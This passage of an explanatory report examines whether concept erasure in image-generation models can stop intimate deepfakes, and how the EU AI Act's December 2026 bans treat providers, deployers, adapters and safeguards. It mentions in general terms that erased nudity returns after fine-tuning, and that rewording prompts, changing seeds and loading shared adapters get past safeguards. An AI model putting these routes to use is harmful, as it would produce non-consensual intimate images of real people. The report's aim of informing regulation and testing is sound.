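Concept erasure can do little to stop a user from adding a new face to a model. A developer can erase a celebrity's name before release, but can't list every private person a user might add later, and the model contains no information about most of them to erase. Erasing nudity is more realistic, because an intimate deepfake needs a body as well as a face, and the developer knows the concept of nudity in advance. But in Li and colleagues' tests, nudity was the concept that returned most readily after harmless fine-tuning. Users can also add nudity with models that other people have shared. Openly sexual models, most of which portray nobody in particular,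 made up less than 5% of the hand-labelled models but accounted for 9% of the monthly downloads of Stable Diffusion variants on Hugging Face and 13% of those of Flux variants.

Commercial services keep their weights private, so users can't attach their own adapters. In October 2026, testers still got blocked images from commercial generators through the wording of their prompts alone, without access to the activations.

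### What the European Union bans

Since 2 December 2026, the EU's AI Act has prohibited certain systems that generate intimate pictures of real people. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added two bans to the Act's list of forbidden practices. One covers systems that generate or manipulate child sexual abuse material. The other covers systems that produce realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of the person in sexually explicit activity, without that person's explicit consent.

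The second ban is narrower than the survey's definition of a deepfake. The ban doesn't cover a fake picture of an actress in a supermarket, cartoonish bodies, or nudes that portray nobody identifiable. It covers edits to an existing intimate picture only if they expose more of the body or change the sexual activity, so brightening the picture isn't covered.

The bans bind two groups. *Providers* place a system on the market or put it into service, and they break the rules in either of two cases:

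- They intend the system to generate the banned material.
- The material is a foreseeable and reproducible result "without requiring significant technical modification", and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards.

*Deployers*, who use a system, break the rules only if they use it for the purpose of making such material. They don't break them by producing it accidentally or by using a poorly protected system for something lawful. The AI Act's definition of a deployer excludes people who use a system for purely personal, non-professional activities, so someone who makes such pictures privately seems to fall under other law, including criminal law, which the new bans leave in place.

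The survey's models are hard to place in these categories. An adapter can't generate images without its base model, and the new articles apply to "AI systems" and don't mention adapters. If the combination counts as a system, offering an adapter for sexual pictures of a named woman would break the first rule. An adapter with a harmless description and harmless sample pictures would be harder to judge.

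For the developer of the base model, much depends on what counts as a significant modification. Writing an unusual prompt clearly doesn't count, while retraining the model on a large collection of pictures probably does. Loading an adapter made by someone else falls between the two because it changes the weights but takes the user very little effort, and the regulation doesn't settle whether it counts.

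### Whether removal inside a model counts as a safeguard

The new rules don't forbid the ability itself. In a recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, the European Union states that the ban shouldn't stop providers from developing systems that are technically capable of generating images. It expects "reasonable and adequate" safeguards, and gives examples:

- data cleaning and refusal training;
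- safe prompt design, and guardrails on prompts while the system runs;
- classifiers, filters and controls on the output;
- usage restrictions, detection of abuse, and procedures for reporting and acting on it.

The listed examples don't include concept erasure or steering, but the list is open, since it gives measures that safeguards "could include". Two of the examples, data cleaning and refusal training, also act on what a model learns rather than on the system around it. The text therefore doesn't exclude erasure, though it doesn't expressly accept it either.

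Erasure could help a provider meet the legal test. If it worked completely, the banned material would no longer be a reproducible result, so the provider wouldn't need to rely on safeguards. Even partial erasure could count as one safeguard among several. The recital treats safeguards as adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. They must also account for foreseeable workarounds that need no significant technical modification.

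A provider could hardly meet that standard by testing only ordinary prompts with one fixed seed. Users can try random seeds, reword prompts and upload pictures without changing the model, and each of these methods has brought erased concepts back in tests. Tests that alter activations or train the weights are less clearly relevant in law.

Showing that a model can no longer produce child sexual abuse material raises a further problem, because the test might itself generate illegal images. The European Union allows for such testing where national law provides a defence for people with a legitimate reason, and it names red-teaming and evaluation as possible examples.

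Providers must also correct misuse that they observe or that others report. The reasonable response depends on how they distribute the system, and the recital mentions open-source releases in particular. A company that runs its own service can add a filter the same day, while a developer who has published the weights can only offer a corrected version.

There is no final guidance on whether removal inside a model is enough. The European Commission published guidelines on the AI Act's forbidden practices in February 2025, but Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, notes that they don't cover the new bans. Guidelines for the new bans exist only as a draft, open for comment until 8 January 2027, according to the Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification’ apps starts to apply*, published the day the bans took effect.

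National authorities and the Commission's AI Office enforce the bans. Fines can reach €35 million or, for a company, 7% of its worldwide annual turnover. On the first day, the European Commission used a separate law, the Digital Services Act, to ask Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta what they do to keep "nudification" apps off their services. These questions cover finished apps, which need no technical skill to use, but not the sites where Hawkins and colleagues found the adapters.
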